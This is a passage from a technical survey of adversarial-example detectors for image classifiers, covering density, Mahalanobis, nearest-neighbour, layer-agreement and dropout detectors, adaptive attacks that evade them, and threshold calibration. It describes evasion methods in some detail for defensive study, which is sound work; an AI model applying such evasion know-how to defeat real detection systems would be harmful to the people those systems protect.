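Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a simple logistic classifier on activations, without any such preparation. Informed attackers evaded it 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 and every time on STL-10. The verifier resisted such attacks much better, but it resembles an adversarially trained classifier more than a detector of abnormal activations. The verifier labelled 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the original classifier. Using it only to check the original classifier's labels lets the defender keep that higher accuracy.

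### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that takes a network's activations as input is fitted to that network. If the defender replaces the classifier, the activations change and the detector may stop working. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep most of the old detector.

Their detector takes activations from four depths of the classifier and compresses each set into a list of 128 numbers. It measures how similar the four lists are, lets each list influence the others in proportion to their similarity, and computes a score from the result. To move the detector, the defender freezes this comparison stage and trains a new compression step for the new classifier. A small correction network then adjusts each new list v using the list w that the old classifier gives for the same image:

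v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, w))

The tanh function's output stays between −1 and 1, so the correction network R can change each number by at most 0.1. The method's main drawback is that the defender has to keep running the old classifier as well as the new one.

The transferred detector had a mean AUROC of 87.7% across three datasets and three pairs of networks, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave 29.9%, which is worse than guessing. With 1% of the new training data, training from scratch was better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. With 5% or more, the transferred detector was ahead on average, though on STL-10 it needed 25% to move ahead. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the transferred detector's accuracy was only 70.8%.

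The attacker in these tests knew both the classifier and the detector and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The results by attack suggest that the search was poor:

| Attack | Steps | AUROC, trained from scratch | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PGD | 20 | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| C and W loss, L-infinity | 40 | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| PGD with adaptive step size | 100 | 87.7% | 91.2% |

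The transferred detector did best against the longest attack, although a longer search should evade a detector at least as well as a single step. This may be partly because the single step fools the classifier less often, and images that fail to fool it may look more normal. Another possible explanation is the attack's loss, which adds the classifier's loss and subtracts the detector's, with equal weights. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so a large rise in it can outweigh a rise in the detector's loss. For example, if the classifier's loss rises from 5 to 15 and the detector's from 1 to 6, the total improves from 4 to 9 even though the image has become easier to detect.

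A further reason for doubt is that informed attackers almost always evaded the logistic classifier, which, like GraphRectify, was not trained against them. The comparison between transferring and retraining may still hold, since both detectors faced the same attacks, but 87.7% probably overestimates how well either would resist a competent attacker. A suitable next test would be the orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, which stops adding distortion toward a goal once that goal is met.

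## Comparing activations with those of clean data

A defender can also build a detector mainly from clean images. One kind measures how far an input's activations are from those of clean training images. Another checks whether activations in different layers are related in the same way as they are for clean images. In principle, neither requires the defender to predict which attacks will be used, but several of the best-known versions use adversarial examples to tune the final decision.

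### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image away from the region that clean images occupy. Let φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, where they expect each class to form a simpler shape than it does in pixels. Their score is

K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

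The sum is over the n clean training images of the class that the classifier assigns to x. The score is high when many of these images are close to x. The detector flags x when the score falls below a threshold.

Suppose the layer has only two units. Four clean cat images have activations (0, 2), (0, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4), and four clean dog images have (6, 2), (6, 4), (10, 2) and (10, 4). The classifier labels a new image "dog", and its activations are (8, 6). The score therefore uses only the clean dog images, whose squared distances from the new image are 20, 8, 20 and 8. With σ = 2, the four terms are 0.007, 0.135, 0.007 and 0.135, and their mean gives a score of 0.071. A second image labelled "dog", at (11, 3), has squared distances of 26, 26, 2 and 2 and scores 0.304. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the first image and accept the second.

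The exponent must be negative. Without the minus sign, a squared distance of 8 would contribute 7.4 and one of 20 would contribute 148, so the farthest image would look the most typical. Carlini and Wagner's printed formula omits the sign, and a defender who copies it will get a detector that ranks images in reverse order.

The bandwidth σ matters as much. At σ = 0.5, even the second image scores almost zero. At σ = 20, both images score 0.966, so the detector cannot separate them. Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the σ that makes the training data most likely. The defender should score each training image against only the others, because including the image itself always favours the narrowest kernel.

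Feinman and colleagues combined this score with dropout uncertainty, which measures how much the class probabilities vary when dropout switches off random units. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. They ran two versions of the iterative attack, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past that point.

| | Fast gradient sign | Iterative, stopped early | Iterative, continued | JSMA | C and W (L0) |
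|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density lower than the original's | 70.1% | 76.4% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Uncertainty higher than the original's | 74.7% | 83.4% | 4.0% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| AUROC, both scores combined | 72.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 92.2% |

The first two rows compare each adversarial example with its clean original, which a deployed detector wouldn't have, so the last row is the better guide to detection. Feinman and colleagues got that result with a logistic regression trained on adversarial examples from the same attacks, so it doesn't show how the detector handles a new attack. They also counted images with random noise as clean in the test, which makes the task harder and more realistic.

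The density score works when an adversarial example lies far from the clean images of the class it is mistaken for. It may fail when the example lies close to them, but the uncertainty score can then help if the example is also near a decision boundary.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density gives every direction the same weight, although clean activations may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a class with mean activations μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

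M(x) = √( (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ) )

This is the length of a whitened vector. As in PCA, write Σ = UΛUᵀ, so that Σ⁻¹ = UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ, and whiten the difference from the mean as z = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(φ(x) − μ). Then

‖z‖² = zᵀz = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ (φ(x) − μ) = M(x)²

In the two-unit example, the clean dogs' activations have a mean of (8, 3) and standard deviations of 2 and 1, with no correlation. Both images labelled "dog" are at a Euclidean distance of 3 from the mean. Their whitened differences are (0, 3) and (1.5, 0), so their Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 1.5. The image at (8, 6) is twice as unusual by this measure because clean dogs vary less in the second unit.

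Lee and colleagues proposed a detector of this kind in 2018. It measures the distance from an input's activations to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes, which takes fewer images to estimate than a separate matrix for each. A logistic regression fitted to adversarial examples then combines the distances from several layers. A defender who uses a single layer can skip the regression and set a threshold using only clean images.

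The method needs little computation or storage. With 1,000 activations, whitening takes about a million multiplications, and the defender stores a matrix and the class means instead of the training images. But components with almost no variance can dominate the distance, as they did for PCA on the border pixels of MNIST.

### Nearest neighbours and local dimension

A simpler approach is to look up the most similar training images and check whether they have the label that the classifier chose. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, did this for OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier. They took the last pooling layer, whose output has 1,024 channels, and averaged each channel over the picture. For each input they found the k = 1,000 nearest training images and computed

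s(x, c) = (total weight of neighbours with label c) / (total weight of all neighbours)

where c is the classifier's label. They flag the input if s is too low. The weights can be equal, fall with the neighbour's rank i as 1/i, or fall with its distance d as 1/d². Suppose the classifier says "dog" and the four nearest neighbours are a cat, a dog and two more cats, at distances of 1, 2, 2 and 4. The score for "dog" is 0.25 with equal weights, 0.24 with rank weights and 0.16 with distance weights.

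Carrara and colleagues generated attacks with L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, using random target classes and assuming attackers didn't know about the detector. The three weightings performed similarly. Whitening the activations and keeping 256 components gave the best accuracy. Within those components, the ordinary distance between two whitened vectors equals the Mahalanobis distance between the originals, so this result supports scaling each direction by its variance.

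Carrara and colleagues also tested clean photographs that OverFeat had mislabelled, and counted them as inputs to reject. A defender who does the same gets warnings about wrong labels on both clean and adversarial images, so can't assume that an alarm means an attack.

Searching takes a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so comparing an input with all of them over 1,024 values takes 1.3 billion multiplications, nearly a quarter of the number Inception v3 uses to classify an image. Keeping 256 components cuts the multiplications by three quarters, and approximate search can cut them further.

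Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, repeats the search at every layer. It counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the proposed label and compares the total with totals for a separate set of clean images. With five layers and ten neighbours at each, an image labelled "dog" might have 32 neighbours of other classes out of 50. If only 3% of the clean images have at least 32, the label gets a credibility of 3%.

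Local intrinsic dimensionality, which Ma and colleagues introduced as a detector in the same year, ignores the neighbours' labels. It estimates how many directions the clean activations spread out in around the input. If they fill d directions evenly, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d. The estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]

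If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7. Distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 26, because the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, as they would be around an isolated point. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high values. To reduce computation, they measure distances to a random batch of clean images instead of the full training set. They compute the score at every layer and train a logistic regression on the scores of clean, noisy and adversarial images.

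| Detector | What it compares each input with | Uses adversarial examples in fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density alone | Training images of the predicted class | No |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | The same, plus repeated runs of the network | Yes |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | One mean per class | No |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | One mean per class at each layer | Yes, in the usual version |
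| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A batch of clean images at each layer | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours, one layer | The whole training set | No |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | The whole training set at each layer | No |

### How the older scores hold up

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared deep k-nearest neighbours and local intrinsic dimensionality with its own detector, which tests agreement between layers. The table gives AUROC against attackers unaware of any detector. Square Attack needs only the classifier's outputs and changes square patches of the image at random.

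| Detector | CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, fast gradient sign | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 59.5% | 89.2% | 78.0% |
| Local dimensionality, attack absent from training | 71.1% | 66.2% | 90.3% | 52.6% |
| Local dimensionality, attack included in training | 73.6% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Yun and colleagues' combined score | 99.9% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

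On ImageNet, local intrinsic dimensionality detected PGD almost perfectly when its logistic regression had been trained on that attack, and hardly better than chance otherwise. Deep k-nearest neighbours was close to chance on CIFAR-10, with 51.2% against PGD.

Deep k-nearest neighbours does not seem to need adversarial training data, although Yun and colleagues list it among the methods that do. In their results, its AUROC is identical whether or not the tested attack was available for training. Its calibration images are clean, so a defender can set it up without choosing an attack.

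Carlini and Wagner confirmed that kernel density detection catches ordinary examples from their attack on MNIST, but it failed on CIFAR-10. When they compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its closest adversarial example, the adversarial example had the higher density 80% of the time. The detector flags inputs with low density, so no threshold could make it reliable.

An adversarial copy can appear more typical than the original photograph because the detector compares an image only with the class the classifier assigns to it. For example, the original may show an unusual cat, while the copy has the activations of a fairly typical dog.

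Feinman and colleagues had found the reverse, with density falling for 92.4% of their C and W examples on the same dataset. They used the L0 version of the attack, and their examples had a mean L2 distortion of 2.70. The L2 version needed a distortion of only 0.169 on Carlini and Wagner's undefended classifier. The two groups also used different networks, so the choice of attack may not explain the whole difference in results. But testing the detector on the larger perturbations does not show that it works against the smaller ones.

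### Evading a distance or density score

Since the density score worked on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner attacked it there. They added a penalty to the usual C and W loss:

max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0)

They set ε to the median of −log K over the training images. If the median is 3 and the current image has a value of 5, the penalty is 2. The penalty reaches zero once the image is at least as typical as half of the training set, and raising the density further doesn't reduce it.

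The attack ran in two stages. An ordinary C and W search first found an image with the wrong label, which the detector usually flagged. A second search started from that image and reduced the penalty. Separating the stages let the attack use a different constant c in each. Mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the change.

Hiding the training images from the attacker did not help the defense. The attack estimated the density from a random sample of 100 images, less than 5% of those available. Carlini and Wagner then gave the defender 95% of the training data and let the attacker build a substitute density score from the other 5%. The attack still succeeded, with no increase in distortion.

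They suggest that density worked better on MNIST because the score amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. The protection seems to depend on the dataset, so a result on MNIST gives little reason to expect the same on photographs.

An attacker can also use gradient descent to reduce the Mahalanobis distance. The gradient of M² with respect to the activations is 2Σ⁻¹(φ(x) − μ). For the image at (8, 6), this is (0, 6), so lowering the second activation reduces the distance. Moving it from 6 to 4 cuts the distance from 3 to 1. The attacker still has to find pixel changes that do this while keeping the label "dog", but can use backpropagation to compute the gradients for both goals.

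A count of neighbours has no useful gradient, so an attacker can instead pick a clean image of the target class and alter the input to match that image's activations, as Tramèr and colleagues did against other detectors. In an ordinary network, an exact match at one layer makes every later layer match too. Deep k-nearest neighbours also checks the early layers, where activations still follow the pixels closely. This makes them harder to match, but it also makes neighbours at those layers weaker evidence of the class.

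In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated local intrinsic dimensionality, an activation-based detector, without an adaptive attack. They used high-confidence adversarial examples made to fool the classifier alone.

### How much the choice of layer matters

*Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Rezaei, 2026), a thesis from Bologna, shows that one score can depend strongly on the layer and the attack. It examines two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The method takes directions from a singular value decomposition of the layer's weights instead of from clean data. Its score, "tail energy", is the sum of the activations' squared coefficients along the 100 directions that the layer amplifies least. If those coefficients were each about 0.1 and an attack doubled them, the tail energy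 would rise from about 1 to about 4.

The table gives AUROC for the larger, 70-layer network. The four attacks make up AutoAttack. The first two are untargeted and targeted versions of PGD with an adaptive step size. FAB searches for the nearest decision boundary.

| Layer | PGD, untargeted | PGD, targeted | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| 17 | 87.1% | 98.4% | 56.3% | 62.9% |
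| 18 | 91.1% | 99.0% | 56.4% | 52.8% |
| 70 (final) | 100.0% | 48.4% | 34.0% | 34.6% |

The middle layers work best for detecting targeted PGD, and the final layer works best for untargeted PGD. At the final layer, FAB and Square examples usually have less tail energy than clean images, which is why their values are below 50%. A detector that flagged unusually low energy would do better on them but would miss the untargeted PGD examples, whose energy is high.

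With layer 18 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the detector cut the success rate of targeted PGD from 100% to 14%. FAB and Square still succeeded 98% of the time, so an attacker would choose one of those.

Rezaei then uses the score to choose which network labels an image. Images with normal energy go to the ordinary classifier and suspicious ones go to an adversarially trained classifier that is harder to fool, so no input is refused. At the same accuracy on clean images, the pair was harder to fool with either PGD attack than the adversarially trained classifier alone. But FAB and Square succeeded against the pair 86% and 88% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% against the adversarially trained classifier alone, so the pair was weaker against an attacker who could choose the most effective attack.

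None of these attacks tried to lower the tail energy. The signal also largely disappeared in an adversarially trained network, so the score can't simply be combined with adversarial training.

### Checking whether the layers agree

An adversarial example's activations often resemble those of its true class in the early layers and those of another class in the late ones. A detector can look for the point where the resemblance changes, even if no single layer has unusual activations.

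Neural-network invariant checking, which Ma, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2019, attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer to get provisional class probabilities, leaving the original weights fixed. A further model learns from clean images only how these probabilities normally change from one layer to the next. If one layer gives "cat" 80% and the next gives "dog" 90%, and clean images rarely show such a jump, the detector flags the image. The detector also checks whether each layer's activations are normal on their own. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) object in *NeuroTrace* that the attached classifiers only approximate what the network does and may add redundant information that hinders detection.

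#### Reconstructing earlier layers from the last one

Yun and colleagues also fit their detector on clean images alone. They first compared clean images with slightly altered copies, using 12 combinations of dataset and network, and measured how much the difference between the two grew from each layer to the next. The growth exceeded its normal range somewhere in the network for 3.6% of harmless alterations, such as flips, crops and random noise, and for 87.5% of attacks. For attacks, the largest jump between layers made up 70% of the total growth on average.

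A deployed detector has no clean copy to compare with, so Yun and colleagues test a single image in another way:

1. Train small networks on clean images to reconstruct each of several earlier layers from the last hidden layer.
2. For a new image, measure the squared reconstruction error e_k at each of those layers.
3. Multiply a measure of how concentrated the errors are by the logarithm of their average.

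The first factor is log(n) − H, where n is the number of layers and H is the entropy of the errors after softmax. If three layers have errors of 1, 1 and 1, H equals log 3 and the score is zero. Errors of 1, 1 and 5 give a first factor of 0.92 and an average error of 2.33, whose log is 0.85, so the score is 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.78.

Reconstructing activations from a later layer cannot test the logits, because no layer comes after them. A second score therefore applies up to six learned transformations to the image and measures whether the class probabilities change a lot while the hidden activations change little. The transformations are trained on clean images to do the opposite, changing the hidden activations a lot and the class probabilities little. Comparing predictions before and after a filter relies on the same principle.

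The detector combines the two scores by finding each one's percentile among clean images, converting it to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and adding the squares. An image at the 97.5th percentile on one score and the median on the other gets 1.96² + 0² = 3.84. Because of the squaring, an unusually low score also raises the total, so an attacker who drives both scores down too far will get the image flagged.

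The extra networks have 1.49 times as many parameters as the ResNet-110 they protect. BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a separate pretrained network, needs 11.9 times as many.

Its AUROC of 96% to 100% in the table above applies to unaware attackers. Yun and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the combined score together on CIFAR-10, using backward-pass approximation where the percentile step blocks the gradient. They minimised

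−(classifier's loss) + λ · (combined score)

with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly withstood the attack. The attacker fooled the classifier and escaped the detector on all the rest. Allowing 25% false alarms raised the share to between 44% and 54%.

These figures may still be too high. At both false-alarm rates the attack worked best with λ = 1, the largest value tried, so putting more weight on the detector might have made it succeed more often. The orthogonal attack of Bryniarski and colleagues left 34% at the same limit and a 5% false-alarm rate, which makes it weaker here than the plain weighted sum. A defender who had run only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated the detector.

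Yun and colleagues checked for masked gradients with SimBA, an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. With the detector in place, the attack failed on 98% of images. But SimBA does not use the detector's score, so this result shows that the detector catches images from an attacker unaware of it, and is only weak evidence about whether gradients are masked.

There is some evidence that fooling the classifier conflicts with lowering the reconstruction score. On 99.8% of 1,000 adversarial images, the gradients for these two goals pointed partly against each other. This slows the attacker at each step, but the attack still overcame the conflict for most images.

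With an adversarially trained classifier in place of the ordinary one, the attack failed on 93% of images when the detector was set to flag 5% of clean images. Setting it to flag half of clean images raised that figure only to 96% or 97%, so most of the robustness probably comes from the classifier rather than the detector.

#### Turning the computation into a graph

Ben Hmida and Khan represent each run of the network as a graph. Each node stands for a unit or channel whose activation exceeds a threshold, and stores the activation's mean, L2 norm and share of zeros. Edges connect nodes in successive layers and store the network's weights. A graph neural network then classifies the whole graph as clean or adversarial. Unlike the detector of Yun and colleagues, this detector needs adversarial examples for training.

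The image tests used a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10 and six attacks, including PGD and Square. Separate detectors for each attack, each trained on 800 clean and 800 adversarial images, were 96.8% to 99.0% accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected 89% to 99% of adversarial images. A single detector trained on all six attacks was more accurate, scoring at least 99.75% on each.

The more demanding test trained the detector on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested it on attacks that do not, then reversed the two. Accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 100%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, in which case one image would change the accuracy by 1.7 points. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, or 76 brightness levels out of 255. Perturbations that large are easy to see, so the results do not establish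 that the detector would detect faint ones.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. The average graph had 2,330 nodes for each of the three attacks measured, and the number of edges differed by less than 0.2%. The edge weights come from the network and don't change with the image. Most of the useful information may therefore be in the activation summaries, which a simpler detector could use directly. Ben Hmida and Khan list testing this as future work.

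NeuroTrace outperformed CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, on every attack tested, for example scoring 99.75% against CIGA's 90.1% on PGD. However, NeuroTrace was trained on the attacks, while CIGA learns only from clean images.

The method currently takes too much time and storage for most live use. Ben Hmida and Khan estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in their description of the method, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds, and each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes. They recommend the method for offline auditing and investigating incidents. They did not test it against an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could try to match the mean and length of each channel's activations to those of a clean image, and both quantities have simple gradients.

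### Rerunning the network with units switched off

Networks normally use dropout only during training, to avoid relying too heavily on any one unit. To compute their uncertainty score, Feinman and colleagues leave it on after training and compare 50 runs of each image. Carlini and Wagner found that the number of runs made little difference above 20.

A defender can save computation by repeating only the last few layers in each rerun. Feinman and colleagues' networks apply dropout only after the last pooling layer, so the convolutional layers before it give the same result every time and need to be computed only once.

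The method requires a network with dropout. The survey *Adversarial Examples* calls this a severe limitation, because newer networks often use batch normalisation instead, which rescales activations during training and has given better results.

On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It caught 75% of ordinary C and W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner give no false-alarm rate for those two figures. Unlike most of the ten detectors they tested, it did better on photographs than on digits.

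An attacker can evade the uncertainty score without knowing that it exists. When Feinman and colleagues let the iterative attack continue past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, only 4% of the resulting images had a higher uncertainty than their originals. The rest lay so far inside the wrong class that switching units off rarely changed the label. They therefore paired the score with kernel density, which detected the same images well.

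Carlini and Wagner's informed attack aimed for this kind of agreement while keeping the distortion small. It succeeded 98% of the time but raised the mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 fivefold, to 1.1, a typical change of five brightness levels per pixel value.

The distortion rose because switching off different sets of units moves the decision boundary to different places. Suppose an attacker moves an image in a fixed direction, and the full network changes its label at a distance of 0.2. In five copies with different units missing, the label might change at 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. An ordinary attack stops just past 0.2, where the copies disagree and the detector flags the image. The attacker has to go past 0.9 to make all five copies agree.

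Fooling many altered copies of a network is much like fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that examples needed about four times the usual distortion to transfer between networks. The dropout defence increased the distortion needed by nearly as much, even for an attacker with full knowledge of it.

For the same reason, keeping the parameters secret adds little protection. On MNIST, examples built against one dropout network fooled a separately trained one 90% of the time, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction among the defences they studied, particularly if researchers could stop adversarial examples from transferring.

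## Setting the alarm threshold and judging a detection claim

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more adversarial examples but also flags more clean images. Defenders usually choose a false-alarm rate first, because they can measure it on clean images, while the detection rate depends on attacks they may never have seen.

### Choosing the threshold from clean images

Yun and colleagues divide their clean images into three parts. They use one to train the detector's networks, one to convert its scores to percentiles, and one only to set the threshold. A defender can set the threshold in four steps:

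1. Finish the detector, so that its scores will not change later.
2. Score n clean images that played no part in building it, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any new image that scores higher.

With 999 images and α = 1%, k is 990. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it raises an alarm only if it lands in the top ten. The false-alarm rate is therefore 1%. The method needs at least 99 images for a rate of 1% and 999 for a rate of 0.1%.

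The 1% is an average over many possible calibration sets. With one set of 999 images, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 9,999 images, it will usually lie between 0.8% and 1.2%.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for models that take both images and text. Its detector counts how many attack-related features an image activates, and its example threshold is the count that only 2% of held-out clean images exceed. The paper avoids calibrating on adversarial images because defenders don't know which attacks a deployed system will face.

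Researchers sometimes set the threshold on the same clean examples they use to report results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this when testing detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted in a document to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a deployed system must fix its threshold in advance.

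### What AUROC and accuracy miss

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores 90% of adversarial images above every clean image, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as clean images. Detector B scores every adversarial image above 95% of clean images but below the other 5%, which might be grainy photographs. Both have an AUROC of 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A detects 90% of adversarial images and B detects none. At a rate of 10%, A detects 91% and B detects all of them.

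*PIDS-Bench* (2026), another test of prompt-injection detectors, found such a reversal in practice. For false-alarm rates below 10%, the area under the curve was 0.937 for a detector built on the language model DistilBERT and 0.850 for one built on DeBERTa. Elsewhere on the curve, the DeBERTa detector did better.

A detector's accuracy depends on its threshold and on the proportion of images that are adversarial. If 100 images in a million are adversarial, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC instead but warned that it is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision also depends on the proportion of adversarial images, so a result from a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images is a poor guide to how a detector will perform where attacks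 are rare.

The detection rate at 1% false alarms is more useful because it describes the detector at a setting someone might use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports it for this reason. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high if attacks are rare.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

If a share π of all images is adversarial, the share of alarms that are real is

π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F)

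where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this to a million images, of which 100 are adversarial. The rates in the second row are the best that Carlini and Wagner got from the hidden-layer detector of Metzen and colleagues.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
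| 81% | 28% | 81 | 279,972 | 0.03% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The detector in the first row is still useful because it narrows the search from a million images to about 10,000. At 30 seconds per alarm, a person could check them in 84 hours. The detector in the second row would require more than 2,300 hours of checking and find fewer attacks.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, perfect detection would increase the number of true alarms only from 95 to 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make almost half of all alarms real, provided the detection rate does not fall at the stricter threshold.

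*PIDS-Bench* calculates the same effect for its detectors. At the same threshold, 89.3% of the DeBERTa detector's alarms are real when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7.0% are real when one in a thousand is.

The share of adversarial images can also change suddenly, since attackers decide how many to send. If 10,000 of the million images were adversarial, 49% of the alarms in the first row would be real. An attacker who can keep trying is also more likely to succeed. If the detector catches each new adversarial image with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

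False alarms also accumulate when one decision depends on many images. At a rate of 1% per image, a task that uses 20 clean images has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. A camera running at 30 frames per second would average 18 false alarms a minute, probably in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike.

### When the clean images change

The calibration method assumes that new clean images come from the same source as the calibration images. A new camera, stronger compression or a change of lighting can break this assumption even without an attack.

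Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution, so a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives 1% false alarms. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate becomes 3.4%. If it raises them by a whole standard deviation, the rate becomes 9.2%, and false alarms in the example of a million images would rise from about 10,000 to 92,000.

Scores can also drift downwards, which is harder to notice. Stronger compression removes fine detail, so it may lower the scores of a PCA detector that measures fine patterns. The false-alarm rate then falls, which looks like an improvement, but adversarial images compressed the same way may also score below the threshold and go undetected.

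Averages can hide a similar problem when some clean inputs are much harder than others. *PIDS-Bench* includes harmless texts that are difficult to tell from attacks. On those texts, the DeBERTa detector's false-alarm rate was at least 15.5% at every threshold where it caught at least half of the attacks. An image detector may likewise work well overall but fail on images from one camera or images taken at night, so a defender should measure false alarms separately for each kind of image.

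Counting alarms is a simple way to notice drift. At 10,000 images a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a defender should expect about 100 alarms a day, usually between 80 and 120. After a day with 150 alarms, or several days with 50 each, someone has to inspect a sample of images to find the cause, because more attacks and a dirty lens can both raise the count.

The remedy for drift is to recalibrate on recent clean images from a trusted source. If the defender instead calibrates on live traffic for a 1% false alarm rate, an attacker who supplies slightly more than 1% of that traffic, all with very high scores, can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all clean images.

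### What to do with a flagged image

A system can refuse a flagged image, pass it to a person, or purify it and classify it again. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, choose the response to suit the application. Content moderators can review a flagged upload, a face-recognition gate can require another proof of identity, and a self-driving car can make a safe stop. These responses also give attackers a reason to trigger the alarm deliberately, since doing so can stop the car or overload the reviewers.

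Their own detector shows how many clean images a refusal policy may have to reject. A small perturbation can push an image only a limited way past the decision boundary, so the detector flags images whose highest class score is not far enough above the second-highest. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of clean images. On an adversarially trained network, it flagged 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of adversarial ones. Most services could not have a person review that many images. The rate was much lower, 3.6%, in an ImageNet test with an L2 limit of 0.1.

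Li and Li give a rule for deciding when refusal is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that the image is adversarial. The system should return a label only if

(1 − q) · (error on clean images) + q · (error on adversarial images) < cost of refusing

where a wrong label costs 1. Suppose q is 0.3, the classifier mislabels 10% of clean images and 90% of adversarial ones, and refusing costs 0.25. The expected error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, which is more than 0.25, so the system should refuse. If q were 0.1, the expected error would be 0.18 and the system should answer. The two options are equal at q = 0.1875.

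Li and Li suggest the 90% error for ten classes when nothing else is known, because a random guess among ten labels is wrong nine times out of ten. A successful attack makes the classifier wrong every time, so a cautious defender would use 100%.

The hard part is estimating q. A detector trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images may assign an image a 99% probability of being adversarial, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one image in 10,000 is adversarial in practice, the defender has to divide those odds by 9,999, which leaves a probability of about 1%.

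The rule can therefore lead a system to ignore an alarm. With 95% detection, 1% false alarms and 100 attacks per million images, a flagged image has a 0.94% chance of being adversarial. The expected error from accepting it is about 0.11, well below the 0.25 penalty for refusing. Refusal is worthwhile only if accepting an adversarial image is at least 16 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That may well be true for a face-recognition gate, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

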